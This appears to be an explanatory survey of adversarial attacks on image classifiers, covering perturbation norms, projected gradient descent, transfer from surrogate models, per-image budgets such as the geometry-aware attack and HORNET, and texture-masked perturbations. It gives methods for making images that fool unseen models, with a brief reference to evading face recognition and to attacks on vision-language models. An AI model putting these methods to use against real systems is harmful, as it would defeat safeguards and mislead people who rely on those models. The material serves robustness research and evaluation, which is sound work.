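# Adversarial attacks that adapt their perturbation to the image and to the target model

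## What a perturbation budget is and how it can be adapted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In computer vision, the input is an image and the alteration is called the perturbation. It adds or subtracts a small number from each pixel value, which usually looks like faint noise. A person still sees a dog, but the model classifies it as an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. This got AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, to label a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

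Most attacks since then have used one fixed limit for every pixel of every image. A growing number of attacks vary that limit by image, region or target model. Their designers hope these perturbations will more often fool models the attacker has never seen. The exact limit strongly affects whether they do and whether the improvement justifies the extra computation.

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change the image, because otherwise the task is trivial. The attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of an ostrich, and the answer "ostrich" would be correct. The limit is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a more physical reason for capping the change to each pixel. An ordinary 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness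 range, so no sensible classifier should react to changes smaller than that. The budgets now in use are well above this threshold, often 8/255 or 16/255.

A numerical limit only roughly matches what people notice. Perceptual metrics, which estimate how different two images look, are meant to match it more closely. A numerical limit also doesn't cover some attacks. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) points to adversarial patches, which are small but plainly visible patterns placed in a scene, and to attacks that generate a new image instead of altering an existing one.

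### Three ways to measure the change

Write δ for the perturbation and δᵢ for the change to one pixel value. A colour pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue. A budget is a norm, meaning a rule that turns the whole list of changes into one size, together with a ceiling ε on that size. Three norms matter here:

- Peak limit (ℓ∞): ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε
- Euclidean limit (ℓ2): ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε
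- Total budget (ℓ1): ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The three limits differ in how far an attacker may concentrate the change. Under the peak limit, each pixel value has its own small allowance, and any unused part cannot go to another value. The total budget is shared across all values, so an attacker may use all of it on a handful of them. The Euclidean limit lies between these two. It permits concentration but penalizes it, since doubling the change to one value quadruples its contribution to the squared sum.

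A perturbation that is small by one norm can be large by another, so a budget means little until the norm is stated. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ1 budget limits the total change, so 12 is enough to turn 12 values from fully dark to fully bright, or to change every value by about 1/255. Changing every value by 0.03 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the total change is 92, nearly eight times the ℓ1 budget.

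### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard way to spend a peak budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it in the frame that most later work has kept. The attacker looks for

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S,

where f is the model, x the image, y its correct label, L the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) and S the set of allowed perturbations. PGD usually starts from a random point in S and repeats four operations:

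1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which says how fast the loss would rise if that value went up.
2. Keep only the sign of each gradient, plus or minus.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the boundary, and any value outside the range from 0 to 255 back into it.

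This example uses four grey pixels on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8, α = 3 and invented gradients. The attack starts from the original image to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 200 | 3 | 64 |
| Gradient, round 1 | 0.9 | −0.02 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value after round 1 | 123 | 197 | 0 | 67 |
| Gradient, round 2 | 0.7 | −0.05 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
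| Value after round 2 | 126 | 194 | 0 | 64 |
| Gradient, round 3 | 0.6 | −0.03 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Value after round 3 | 128 | 192 | 0 | 61 |
| Total change | +8 | −8 | −3 | −3 |

In round 3, pixel A would have reached 129 and pixel B 191, but clipping limited each to a change of 8. Pixel C reached black after one round and could not get any darker. The updates to pixel D reversed direction when its gradient changed sign. The largest change is 8 and the changes total 22, a mean of 5.5 per pixel value.

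Pixels A and B both received the full allowance, though A matters far more. Multiplying each pixel's change by its gradient gives a rise in loss of about 6 for A and less than 0.3 for B. The sign operation causes this difference to be ignored. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out that taking the sign amounts to dividing each gradient by its own size, which removes the information about which pixels matter most. This is sensible under a peak limit, because A can't use B's allowance. With a total budget of 22 and no cap on single values, the attacker would do better to put the whole budget into A. If A's gradient stayed at 0.6, the loss would rise by about 14, against about 9 for the PGD result. Maini and colleagues likewise define the steepest step for each norm. The ℓ∞ step moves every value by the same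 amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient itself, and the ℓ1 step, on their definition, changes only the value with the largest gradient.

To test how well PGD maximizes the loss within the budget, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients will hardly do better. The perturbations were far apart, with angles near 90 degrees between them. An image therefore has many different perturbations that raise the model's loss by about the same amount, which becomes important when a second model is involved.

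A strong white-box evaluation can take up to thousands of iterations, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), while attacks meant to transfer to other models generally use ten.

### Surrogates and transfer

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires access to the model's internals. Attacks with that access are called white-box, and those without it are called black-box. Some black-box attacks send many queries to the model and use its outputs to adjust the perturbation. In others, the attacker sends no queries, computes the perturbation on a surrogate model whose internals are accessible, and then gives the finished image to the target model. If the target also misclassifies the image, the perturbation has transferred.

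Adversarial examples transferred between networks in the first experiments. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits on a small network with two layers of 200 units and fed them to another with two layers of 100 units. The second network, which had made no errors on the clean images, misread 20.3 percent of them. Larger random noise (0.1 against 0.065, as a root mean square) caused no errors, so the damage came from the direction of the change. When the digits were made on the second network, the first misread only 6.6 percent, an early sign that some surrogates produce more transferable examples than others.

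Researchers have offered several overlapping explanations for why perturbations transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst perturbation under a peak limit ε shifts the output by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 8/255 the shift is about 4,700 times m. Random changes of ±ε would largely cancel, typically shifting the output by about 12 times m if all weights are equally large. Models whose weights point in similar directions should then be fooled by the same perturbation. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) also links transfer to the alignment of perturbations with weight vectors, and adds model complexity as a factor. It cites findings that related architectures yield similar perturbations.

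Perturbations from a single network mostly look like noise, but *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same image and found recognisable shapes, in one case a frog. This suggests that each network's perturbation contains a noisy and partial version of features that the networks share, though the paper does not rule out other causes.

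Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reached a related conclusion by studying adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on attacked images. They crafted perturbations at 16/255 on four surrogate architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1 percent accuracy against perturbations from standard surrogates, but 13.2 percent against those from adversarially trained surrogates. For standard targets, the corresponding figures were 32.9 and 26.6 percent. Awad and colleagues think adversarial training gives models similar robust features and therefore a common weakness. The much larger drop in accuracy for adversarially trained targets fits this explanation.

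Transfer is usually partial, and pushing harder on the surrogate can make it worse. The cleanest figures come from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, who ran over a hundred attacks under common settings: a peak limit of 16/255, ten iterations and a step of 1.6/255 for attacks that seek any wrong label. (Targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label, got 300 iterations.) The outcome measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial images that the target misclassifies:

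ASR = (number of images with f(x + δ) ≠ y) / (number of adversarial images).

Most runs used a surrogate called ResNet-50, a convolutional network that scans an image with small filters. Four of the targets were vision transformers or close relatives, which differ most from ResNet-50 because they relate patches of the image to one another.

| Attack | ASR on ResNet-50 | Mean ASR on the four transformers |
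|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 16.0% |
| Ten steps (PGD without the random start) | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 22.8% |
| Momentum and random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 40.5% |
| Momentum and four convolutional surrogates | 99.4% | 54.4% |

The ten-step attack fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers less well than the single-step attack. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting, because the perturbation exploits quirks of ResNet-50 that other models lack. The remaining rows show the basic remedies. Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one, so that an unusual gradient in one round doesn't determine the direction of the step. Random resizing and padding changes the surrogate's input slightly each time, which favours perturbations that still work after small changes to the image. Attacking several surrogates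 at once favours perturbations that exploit their shared weaknesses, but requires a gradient from each surrogate in every round. None of these remedies changes the budget, so an adaptive attack has to outperform them before its success can be attributed to its adaptation.

The ASR formula counts every wrong answer as a success, including any that the model would have given on the clean image. That probably explains why an adversarially trained target in the same benchmark shows rates near 40 percent under even the weakest attacks. Awad and colleagues report the target's remaining accuracy instead. Vision-language models answer in free text, so each study of them must first decide what counts as an error.

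### What an attack can adapt

An attack can adapt its budget to each image by making the ceiling ε a function of the image, ε(x). An image near the model's decision boundary then gets a smaller budget, and one that is harder to attack gets a larger one. In one sense this idea is older than the fixed budget, since Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each image that would make the model misclassify it.

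An attack can adapt where in the image the change goes. The peak limit then becomes |δᵢ| ≤ ε·mᵢ, where the values mᵢ form an allocation map that sets how much of the budget each pixel may receive. The attack may derive this map from the image itself, such as its texture, or from an importance map, which scores how strongly each pixel or patch affects a model's output. Attacks whose budget depends on the image or on regions within it are called content-adaptive.

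Model-aware attacks adapt to the target model by choosing or weighting surrogates that resemble it, or by imitating the way it resizes and crops its input. The categories can be combined freely. For example, an attack that uses an importance map computed on a surrogate is both content-adaptive and model-aware.

The word "adaptive" has two other common uses in this literature. In work on defences, an adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Awad and colleagues use the word this way in noting that early defences which hid their gradients gave a false sense of security and were broken by adaptive attacks. The word can also describe the step size. Tao and colleagues describe Auto-PGD as adjusting the step according to the overall budget and the progress of the optimisation, and their own method scales each pixel's step by a running record of past momentum. Both kinds of attack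 can use a uniform perturbation limit.

An adaptive attack can change which perturbations are allowed, by altering the set S in the formula above, or it can steer the optimiser within S by altering the loss, the gradient or the step. This distinction matters most for reading the evidence. Suppose the attacker raises pixel A's cap from 8 to 14 and lowers pixel B's from 8 to 2. The sum of the caps is unchanged, and if A's gradient holds at 0.6, A adds a further 3.6 to the loss on the surrogate while B loses about 0.2. The gain is real, but the peak has risen from 8 to 14, and a uniform attack with a peak of 14 would also have done better than one with a peak of 8. If the caps instead stay at 8 and the attacker only shrinks B's steps, nothing is gained on the surrogate, so any benefit has to be a less visible perturbation or better transfer.

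Transfer can improve by that route, and the restarts of Mądry and colleagues suggest why. If many distant perturbations degrade the surrogate equally, an attacker can choose the ones that also degrade other models. The Adaptive Image Transformation Learner uses a small trained network to pick, for each image, the combination of transformations through which to compute the gradient. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with the usual peak limit of 16/255, its ASR on the standard vision transformer is 52.7 percent, against 27.5 percent for random resizing and padding. Fitting the attack to the image doesn't always improve transfer. The Input-Diversity-based Adaptive Attack, which adapts its step sizes region by region, averaged 8.7 percent on the same benchmark's targeted task, the lowest of the four attacks of its type built for that task.

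Whether an allocation map loosens the limit or only steers the optimiser within it also depends on the norm. Under a peak limit, moving change from B to A beyond A's cap breaks the limit. Under a total budget, the same move stays within S, because that budget doesn't restrict where the change goes. The matching control is a uniform attack with the same peak in the first case and the same total in the second.

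## A separate budget for each image: the geometry-aware attack

The most direct way to adapt a budget is to give every image its own ε. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm*, were, as far as they knew, the first to build a transfer attack on this idea. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) extended the tests in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. They called the attack geometry-aware because the right budget depends on how far an image lies from the target model's decision boundary, the border in the space of all images where the model's predicted class changes. The largest peak limit in these early papers, 20/255, now looks generous. According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), transfer benchmarks have moved from 16/255 to 8/255 and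 even 4/255, because 16/255 has become fairly easy for strong attacks.

The 2021 paper illustrates how much the perturbation needed to fool a model varies between images. A uniform attack at 4/255 was enough to make the target model label a Rhodesian ridgeback as a bloodhound. An American robin kept its label at 4/255 but was labelled a "Virginia fence" at 12/255. A koala was not misclassified until 20/255, when the model labelled it a wall clock. To fool the model on all three images with a uniform budget, an attacker has to use 20/255 throughout, which gives the ridgeback at least five times the change it needed.

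Searching for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, as Szegedy and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the search ends just past the surrogate's boundary and other models have their boundaries elsewhere. In *HORNET*, Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025) ran six minimum-change attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. All six fooled it on every image, but the perturbed images fooled four defended classifiers at most 5.6 percent of the time.

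### Choosing the budget with a validation model

Ideally the attacker would solve this problem for each image:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖∞ subject to g(x′) ≠ y,

where x′ is the altered image, y its correct label and g the target model. Without access to g, nobody can check the condition. Liu and colleagues borrow the usual remedy for choosing between trained models, which is to test them on data held back from training. They divide the available surrogates into training models, which supply the gradients, and validation models, which only check the result. If a group has several members, the attack averages their outputs. It then works through up to K rounds:

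1. Set the budget for round k to kε/K, so that it rises in equal steps to the maximum ε.
2. Run an ordinary fixed-budget attack on the training models within that budget, starting from the image that the previous round produced.
3. Give the result to the validation model and read off the probability it assigns to the correct class.
4. If that probability is below a threshold η, stop and keep the image. Otherwise go on to the next round. After round K, keep the image whatever the probability.

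The attack can't use its training models for the check, because it fools them so easily that most searches would end in the first round. The threshold also requires more than a misclassification. With η = 0.01, the validation model must give the correct class a probability below 0.01, which puts the image some distance past the model's decision boundary.

Step 2 can use any fixed-budget attack. The main tests used ten gradient-sign steps per round, with momentum, random resizing and padding, and a small blur of the gradient. The blur favours perturbations that still work when the image shifts slightly.

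Take a maximum of 16/255, K = 4 and η = 0.01, with invented probabilities for an easy and a hard image:

| Budget | Easy image: probability of the correct class | Hard image: probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 4/255 | 0.004, stop | 0.91 |
| 8/255 | | 0.55 |
| 12/255 | | 0.08 |
| 16/255 | | 0.02, out of rounds |

The attack stops on the easy image after ten steps, with a change of 4/255. The hard image takes forty steps. At 12/255 the validation model gives the correct class a probability of 0.08, so its answer is very probably wrong already, but 0.08 is above the threshold and the attack continues. It finishes at 16/255 without meeting the stopping condition, and the attacker submits the image anyway.

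### The score and the 16-point gain

An attack that varies its budget needs a measure that takes account of both success and size. Liu and colleagues give each image that fools the target a reward of 1/εᵢ, where εᵢ is its peak change on the 0–255 scale, and give failures nothing. The mean over all N images is the score:

score = (1/N) · Σ 1/εᵢ over the images that fool the target = ASR × mean reward of the successful images.

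The mean reward of a uniform attack is 1/ε, so any mean reward can be converted to the uniform budget that would produce it. For example, a mean reward of 0.115 corresponds to a budget of 8.7/255.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, K = 5 and a maximum of 20/255, with the convolutional network Inception-ResNet-v2 as the target. The target classified 99.9 percent of the clean images correctly, so almost none of the ASR comes from images it would have misclassified without an attack. The table shows each method at the setting that gave it its highest score. The last two columns convert the mean rewards into uniform budgets, in units of 1/255.

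| Attack used in step 2 | ASR, uniform | ASR, per image | Equivalent budget, uniform | Equivalent budget, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding | 61.1% | 69.4% | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| With gradient blur | 57.3% | 67.9% | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| With gradient blur and momentum | 63.9% | 69.4% | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| With gradient blur and mixed-in images | 68.1% | 82.5% | 8.0 | 7.7 |

The per-image attack does better than the uniform one on both measures in every row. In the version with blur and momentum, its ASR was up to 16.1 points higher at the same mean reward of 0.115, and its mean reward was up to 43 percent higher at the same ASR of 80 percent.

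To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues gave the uniform attack extra iterations until the combined length of its steps matched that of the search, which takes more steps because it runs through several rounds. But matching the mean reward is a much looser control than matching the budget. Suppose both images in the worked example fool the target. Their rewards are 1/4 and 1/16, with a mean of 0.156. A uniform attack that fooled the target on both images would get the same mean reward with a budget of 6.4/255, while the mean budget used here is 10/255. This gap appears whenever budgets vary, because the mean reward corresponds to the harmonic mean of the successful budgets, which is then always below their ordinary mean.

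Failures distort the comparison further. If the hard image doesn't fool the target, it drops out of the average and the mean reward rises to 0.25. The attack then scores the same as one with a uniform budget of 4/255, although it changed one of its two images by four times that much. The 1/ε formula also raises the reward most for improvements that people are least likely to notice. Cutting a change from 8/255 to 4/255 raises the reward ten times as much as cutting one from 20/255 to 16/255.

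So the 16 points reflect how little change the per-image attack needs for a given ASR, not better transfer under the same peak limit. A uniform attack at 20/255 would perturb every easy image more and would very likely fool at least as many targets. Liu and colleagues likewise say that their attack makes perturbations harder to see without losing transfer.

A more serious gap is in the surrogate models. The per-image attack had six, three for training and three for validation. The uniform attack evidently used only the three training models, because its best score moved between 6.4 and 8.7 percent when the same six models were divided differently. An attacker with six models and a uniform budget would compute gradients on all of them, and Liu and colleagues found that adding models to both the training and validation groups raised the score considerably. Without a uniform attack on all six,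 it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the varying budget and how much from the three extra models.

### Dividing the surrogates

With six models there are 20 ways to choose three for training. Trying them all on the target would defeat the purpose, so Liu and colleagues use only the surrogates to predict which division will work. They measure the transfer rate wᵢⱼ for every pair, which is the share of adversarial images made on model i that also fool model j. For each division they add the average rate within the training group, the average rate within the validation group, and twice the average rate from the training group to the validation group. A low total suggests that the division will work well.

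Low transfer within a group means that its models differ, so their average is informative about models in general. Low transfer from the training group to the validation group keeps the check strict. If the two groups were identical, nearly every image would pass in the first round with a perturbation that fools no other models. Across six experiments that each tried every possible division, the total had an average correlation of about −0.82 with the final score.

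The source of the improvement depended on how the models were divided. With three convolutional networks for training and a mostly transformer validation group, the total was lowest and the score rose from 8.66 to 11.6 percent. The ASR, calculated from the score and the mean reward, stayed at about 80 percent, so the whole gain came from smaller perturbations. With the groups swapped, the score rose from 6.41 to 8.23 percent. The relative improvement was close to 30 percent in both cases, but in the second the mean reward hardly changed and the gain came from the ASR, which rose from about 50 to 64 percent.

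### When the validation model doesn't resemble the target

The attack depends on how well the validation model stands in for a target the attacker has never seen. If the validation model is easier to fool, the search stops too early and the image fails to fool the target, while a validation model that is harder to fool makes the search change the image more than necessary.

The main experiment favored the method in this respect because its validation group included Inception-v3, a close relative of the target, Inception-ResNet-v2. In Liu and colleagues' table of transfer rates, images made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 76 percent of the time, the highest rate from any surrogate. The same images fooled Swin-B, a transformer, only 17 percent of the time, so Inception-v3 would be a poor guide to the budget that Swin-B requires.

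The attack also used feedback from the target, since Liu and colleagues chose η by trying values from 0.001 to 0.9 on it and keeping the one that scored best. They argue that this takes few queries, and the table above also shows the uniform attack at its best setting. But the best η changed with how the surrogates were divided, so an attacker who can't test values on the target has to guess.

Adversarially trained classifiers were harder to fool. The attacker made the images with ordinary surrogates and tested them on ten other classifiers, six of them adversarially trained. Five of those six lost only 1.5 to 3.3 points of accuracy. One of these five fell from 66.9 to 64.7 percent, although PGD with access to that model cut its accuracy to 35.7 percent at just 4/255. A small change was therefore enough to fool the model, but the surrogates pointed the attack in the wrong direction, and the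 validation models couldn't detect this. A second version of the attack, which shifts an image's colours and textures and has no cap on individual pixels, reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 28.5 percent.

Katzir and Elovici (2021) had already questioned whether any stand-in could do this job in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*. They trained 100 target models that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights, using handwritten digits. They then made 100 perturbations for each of 1,000 images and recorded what share of the targets each one fooled. That share had a standard deviation of only 0.02 between perturbations of the same image, compared with 0.18 across all images and perturbations.

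This is partly encouraging for per-image budgets, since it suggests that the image matters much more than the particular perturbation. Katzir and Elovici are more pessimistic. They conclude that even an attacker who knows the target's architecture, training data and training method can't tell whether a given image will fool it, and that someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition can't accept a 20 percent chance of failure. However, their perturbations put images right at the surrogate's boundary, and the threshold η is meant to push images beyond it. The validation step can plausibly raise the average success rate, but it doesn't guarantee success for any single image.

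### The 2021 competition

The best evidence from targets that the attackers didn't know comes from a contest run by Alibaba with several universities. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. Entrants could change images as much as they liked, provided that a person would still recognise the content. In the final stage, the organisers ran each team's code on 5,000 private images. Five people judged each image that fooled the target. They voted on whether its meaning had changed, in which case it scored zero, and rated its quality on a five-point scale.

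Liu and colleagues won with 2,210 points and an average quality rating of 2.85, against 2,114 points and 2.3 for the runner-up. Their score and rating together imply that they fooled the target on about 78 percent of the images. They report finishing first of 1,559 teams, but Chen and colleagues count 3,007 submissions from around one hundred teams, so the 1,559 probably includes every team that registered.

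The entry used η = 0.01, eight training models, eight validation models and budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 or 64 out of 255. The largest budget is a quarter of the brightness range and would be clearly visible, which fits with the rating of 2.85 out of 5. Results from the earlier stages hint at how well the attacks transfer, because the organisers replaced the target models between stages. Two other teams in the top five had a higher ASR in the first stage, at 92.8 and 95.1 percent, but fell to 76.6 and 80.0 percent on the new models. The winners went from 87.0 to 82.8 percent, the best of the five.

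The result shows that the method as a whole worked against unknown models with human judges. It can't show what the varying budget contributed, because the teams also used different surrogates and attacks. The second-placed team, for instance, put its changes in the image's high frequencies, where people notice them less.

### Measuring attackability without a stand-in

If the image matters as much as Katzir and Elovici's figures suggest, it might be possible to estimate its budget from the image alone. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, propose a score for attackability, meaning how easily an attack corrupts a given image. They noticed that images with small objects and faint textures fall more often. Photographs in which a harp fills much of the frame tend to resist, while murky underwater pictures of sturgeon tend to give way. Their measure, object texture intensity, runs a simple edge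 filter over the image, keeps only the part that covers the main object and averages the absolute values:

OTI(x) = (1/n) · ‖object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x)‖₁,

where n is the number of pixel values, f the edge filter, ∗ its application to the image and object(x) a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. A low value means an attackable image. The explanation is again geometric: shrinking or blurring an object moves the image towards the decision boundary, so small and faint objects should start out close to it.

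Liang and colleagues ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way. With a uniform budget of 10/255, the ASR on the tenth ranked most attackable averaged 13.39 points higher than on a random selection. Against adversarially trained targets, the difference was 12.24 points. The score needs no surrogate classifier, but it uses a separate neural network to locate the object.

Part of the 13 points may be errors that the target would have made on the clean images, since small, faint objects are hard to classify even without an attack. The score also ranks images without setting a budget for each. In a further test, two attacks that query the target needed smaller perturbations for images with low scores, which supports the idea behind ε(x). But turning a score of, say, 0.05 into a budget of 6/255 would still require calibration on some model, and the result would again depend on how closely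 that model resembles the target.

### HORNET: checking the budget on the target

Wu and colleagues check each budget on the target itself instead of on a stand-in. Under a peak limit, their method HORNET starts with a budget of 1/255, runs an ordinary attack on a surrogate, and tests the result on the target. It doubles the budget until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval to find the smallest budget that works. It makes at most 20 queries per image, each of which needs a new run of the attack, and the results level off after five to seven queries. The method works with all the norms described earlier, and Wu and colleagues combined it with 41 existing implementations of fixed-budget attacks.

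In exchange, the attacker needs a target that answers queries, and gets up to 20 attempts, while the geometry-aware attack gets one. The reported success rates also come from a very loose limit. HORNET combined with PGD fooled four defended CIFAR-10 classifiers 98.1 percent of the time on average, but the search could raise the peak limit to 1.0, which is enough to replace the picture completely. These rates don't measure success at 8/255 or 16/255.

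Wu and colleagues compare HORNET with a method they attribute to Liu and colleagues, which reached 75.2 percent. That method differs from the one described above because it has no validation model and tries budgets from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.02, checking each on the target. Its lower maximum budget alone would make some attacks fail.

The reported perturbation sizes are also puzzling. Against one adversarially trained classifier, the median peak change was 0.005 for HORNET with PGD and 0.24 for the stepwise search with PGD. If 0.005 were enough for half the images, the stepwise search, which runs the same attack, should have succeeded on most of those at 0.02, its first step above zero. Its coarser grid can't explain a gap that large, so the medians are weak evidence of how much smaller HORNET's perturbations are.

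Testing on the target determines only the size of the change, and its direction still comes from the surrogate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poorly matched surrogates may reduce transfer, and their results support this. They attacked a classifier defended by purification, which cleans images before the classifier reads them. The strongest version of PGD they tried fooled it 53.9 percent of the time with a single undefended surrogate and 98.4 percent of the time with several surrogates.

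## Larger changes where they are harder to see

The geometry-aware attack and HORNET give each image its own limit on how much a pixel can change, but that limit is the same for every pixel in the image. People notice changes more easily in smooth areas than in textured ones, an effect vision researchers call texture masking. If an attacker adds 8 to a few pixel values in a clear sky, a speck appears because the neighbouring pixels are almost identical. The same change disappears in a patch of grass, where the blades already differ by 30 or 40. *GreedyFool* (2020) demonstrates the effect by changing a three-by-three block of pixels by 100, which is easy to spot in a smooth part of the picture and hard to find in a textured part.

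An attacker can use the image's texture to set how much each pixel may change, so that pixels in the grass may change more than pixels in the sky. This might make the perturbation harder to see, and it might make it transfer better to other models, but the two claims need different controls. To test visibility, researchers have to compare attacks that fool the target equally often and find out which one people notice less. To test transfer, they have to compare equally visible attacks and count how many unseen models each one fools.

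### Croce and Hein's limit for each pixel

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, gave an early formula for such a limit. They wanted to fool a classifier by changing very few pixels. Without a limit, the changed pixels take on colours unlike their surroundings and are easy to see. A uniform cap has to be tiny to stay hidden in a sky, so they let the cap follow the local variation:

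x′ᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢ · σᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ

σᵢⱼ = √min(hᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of pixel i in colour channel j, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation h covers the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and v covers the pixel and those above and below. The attacker chooses λᵢ, one number for all three channels, so the pixel mostly gets lighter or darker and keeps roughly the same colour. The constant κ sets the overall strength, and Croce and Hein used 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

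The largest change a pixel may receive is therefore κ · σ · x. The table gives this limit for invented patches that all have a centre value of 120 out of 255.

| | Flat patch | Textured patch | Vertical edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, centre, right | 120, 120, 121 | 80, 120, 160 | 120, 120, 220 |
| Above, centre, below | 119, 120, 121 | 70, 120, 170 | 120, 120, 120 |
| Horizontal deviation (h × 255) | 0.47 | 32.7 | 47.1 |
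| Vertical deviation (v × 255) | 0.82 | 40.8 | 0 |
| σ | 0.043 | 0.358 | 0 |
| Largest change (out of 255) | ±2.1 | ±17.2 | 0 |

The smaller deviation is about 69 times as large in the textured patch as in the flat one, and the square root reduces this to a factor of about 8. The edge is allowed no change, although the pixel values across it differ a lot, because changes along a straight horizontal or vertical edge are easy to see. *GreedyFool* measures texture as the standard deviation over the whole three-by-three window, which would be high for the same edge. Oddly, the allowance in the colour formula grows with brightness, so a black pixel can't change at all.

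Hiding the change this way made the attack weaker. Croce and Hein tested a version of PGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 88 percent accuracy. When the formula limited the changes, the attack could alter up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels, and the classifier still got 27.6 percent of the images right. Without the formula, changing ten pixels cut accuracy to 7 percent. Their only evidence that the changes are invisible is a set of example images. They ran the attacks directly on the classifiers they wanted to fool, so the results don't show whether the attacks transfer to other classifiers.

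### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

Later studies mostly rely on perceptual metrics. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images window by window on brightness, contrast and pattern, and gives 1 for identical images. Suppose the noise is unrelated to the picture and leaves the average brightness of a window alone. If s is the variance of the original pixel values in the window and n the variance of the noise, the score with the usual constants simplifies to

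SSIM = (2s + 58.5) / (2s + n + 58.5).

With noise of ±8, the noise variance n is 64. A flat window has variance s = 0 and scores 0.48, while a textured one with a standard deviation of 33 scores 0.97. SSIM thus includes a form of texture masking, so an attack that moves its noise from sky to grass will almost automatically score higher. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that people see less of the noise.

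LPIPS feeds both images through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are, with 0 for identical images. *RAID* (2025), a set of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports both LPIPS and SSIM at three peak limits. The average LPIPS was 0.09 and the average SSIM 0.85 at 8/255, 0.24 and 0.63 at 16/255, and 0.40 and 0.47 at 32/255. *RAID* treats a low LPIPS only as low measured distortion and doesn't claim that people would miss the change.

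SSIM handles colour poorly. *Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a method of protecting photographs from misuse by video generators, partly by shifting their colours. The method had the lowest SSIM of the six compared, 0.80 against 0.82 to 0.86 for the others. Its designers argue that people notice such shifts less than the score suggests, but they offer no viewers' judgements to support this.

Experiments with people have given different results on how well the metrics match human perception. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), participants judged when an altered image became just noticeably different. Pixel norms, SSIM and distances between network features all failed to match their judgments. The closest was the 3-norm, which cubes the pixel changes before adding them up, but it still left a lot of variation unexplained. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that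 LPIPS based on AlexNet tracked the visibility of various attacks better than the Euclidean norm or SSIM did. The two results may be compatible, since a metric can rank attacks from subtle to obvious without locating the point at which a change becomes visible. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) raises the possibility that perturbations too small for people to see could mislead LPIPS, which itself relies on a neural network.

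### What viewers notice

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports two tests of whether people could spot images perturbed by M-Attack-V2, an attack on vision-language models. Viewers labeled 25 perturbed and 25 clean images, shown in random order. They identified 42 percent of the perturbed images when the perturbation limit was 16/255 and 27.4 percent when it was 8/255. At the lower limit they also mislabeled more of the clean images, which suggests that many of their answers were guesses.

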